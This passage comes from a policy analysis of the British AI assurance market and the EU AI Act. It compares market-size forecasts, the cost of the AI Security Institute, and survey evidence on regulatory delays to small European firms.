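The institute may have helped the industry since then, for example by giving testers free software. But it studies the dangers of advanced AI, whereas most assurance customers want to avoid damage to their reputation. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and only 35% with red teaming, the work the institute is best known for.

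### How £1 billion becomes £18.8 billion

| Forecast for Britain | Year | What it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion (DSIT, 2024) | 2035 | Gross value added | The industry keeps growing about as fast as in the previous five years |
| Over £18.8 billion (UK government, 2025) | 2035 | Gross value added | Britain removes barriers to widespread use of AI |
| Almost £18 billion (Social Market Foundation, 2024) | 2030 | Revenue | Britain wins 8.5% of a $276 billion world market |

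DSIT's forecast requires the industry to grow about 18.5% a year for eleven years from 2024. An industry can grow that fast from a small base, but few sustain it for that long. The department thinks growth could be faster, because the forecast assumes that many of today's obstacles remain. But its estimate of unmet demand ranges from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, so even the amount companies would buy now is far from certain.

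The roadmap's £18.8 billion figure would require growth of about 30% a year. The UK government doesn't show how it calculated the figure, and the condition it attaches is about the use of AI in general. It seems to assume that companies that use more AI will pay others to do more checks. They might instead do the checks themselves, or have AI do them cheaply.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the government forecasts that the industry will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the roadmap gives the date as 2035. Reaching £18.8 billion by 2030 would require growth of about 63% a year. On DSIT's slower path, the industry would be worth about £2.8 billion in 2030.

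The earlier date may come from the Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, which presented work by analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They assumed that Britain's share of the world market would be similar to its share in cybersecurity. Their figure is revenue, which is larger than value added because it includes what firms pay their suppliers. They also wanted the government to spend £60 million on the industry and plan for mandatory assurance standards agreed with the EU and the United States. The government has since announced an £11 million fund and has not made any general assurance standard mandatory.

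All three forecasts depend on customers trusting the testers. The 2025 roadmap says the quality of services on sale is unclear, and cites a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* still found no agreed set of skills for testers and no professional body.

Demand for outside AI assurance is uneven across defence and security agencies. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that national security organisations do most assurance themselves, because they began before there were good outside suppliers. The armed forces and police rely more on contractors. The police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory in turn hired a private company.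 Slow procurement and confusion about what is on offer hold back other purchases.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists positive externalities among the obstacles to growth. The public-good problem applies to companies too, because a company that pays for a thorough test gets only part of the benefit. A law requiring tests would raise demand, and foreign laws may already be doing so. DSIT cites research finding that British customers increasingly look to the AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they choose assurance services. Europe's rules might therefore bring British testers more work than Britain's own reputation does.

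### What Britain's institute costs

The AI Security Institute has had £360 million in public funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. If the British government collects a third of any extra output in tax, the institute would need to raise British companies' output by about £1.08 billion for the government to recover the £360 million. That is slightly more than the whole assurance industry's output in 2024.

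The economic case for the institute is weak so far, so it has to justify its budget mainly by making people safer. Britain did not set it up to make a profit, and a warning that stopped one serious attack on hospitals or banks could be worth more than the institute's entire cost without appearing in any count of jobs or exports.

### Delays in Europe

European companies bear more of the cost of leading on AI safety because the EU chose to legislate. The EU conceded, in the regulation that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, that slow preparation had made the burden "heavier than expected". This is good evidence, since the EU had good reason to play the problem down.

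In a survey published in October 2025 by the App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, nearly 60% of small European firms said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). A third of the European firms had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely with requirements on data handling and safety checks.

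The group campaigns for lighter rules, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its money came from Apple, which has fought the EU over its app store. Firms with the strongest complaints may also be more likely to answer such a survey. Their answers may still be true, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one in the headline.

In the United States, which has no general AI law, 44% of firms reported delays, so much of the European figure can't be due to the AI Act. European rules might explain the remaining gap of about 16 percentage points, if the two groups of firms were otherwise alike. Most of the Act's requirements had not taken effect when the survey came out, so much of the gap is probably due to older laws, such as the data protection regulation, and to preparation for the Act. The figures also don't distinguish a week's delay from a year's.

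Not every delay is a loss, and the survey doesn't show which ones are. The rule worked if a firm removed a feature because it leaked customers' medical records. But if the feature was harmless and the firm removed it because it couldn't afford a lawyer to confirm that, customers lost something for no gain in safety.

More neutral critics share some of the concern. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause to the AI Act while the EU assessed further risks. According to Jones, the OECD found that European companies are often too small and too constrained by regulation to benefit from new technologies. They are small partly because the European market is divided along national lines, a problem the Act is supposed to help overcome.

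### One law for 27 countries

The EU argues that a common rule costs companies less than 27 different ones. It adopted the 2026 amendments, like most of the original Act, under Article 114 of its treaty, which lets it harmonise single-market law. As an invented example, if each national AI law cost a company €50,000 to follow and the European one cost €200,000, a company selling in ten countries would save €300,000 under the European law, while one selling only in Portugal would pay an extra €150,000. An expanding company and a small local one could therefore have good reason to disagree about the same law.

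The saving also depends on what member states would have done without the Act. According to its preamble, some had already explored national rules, so differing laws across the EU were a real possibility. But if most states would have passed no rules, like most countries outside Europe, the Act added costs without removing any.

The EU also argues that people will use more AI if they trust it. DSIT's focus groups offer some indirect support, because participants judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. Only 35 people took part, and what people say in a focus group is a poor guide to what they buy. Jones also mentions scholars who argue that clear, consistent rules can help innovation, especially in small companies.

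The Act has not been especially clear or consistent so far, because its dates were changed late and standards are missing. Companies that prepared early have already paid lawyers and consultants, but they can't use a European certificate to win customers until the certification system is working.
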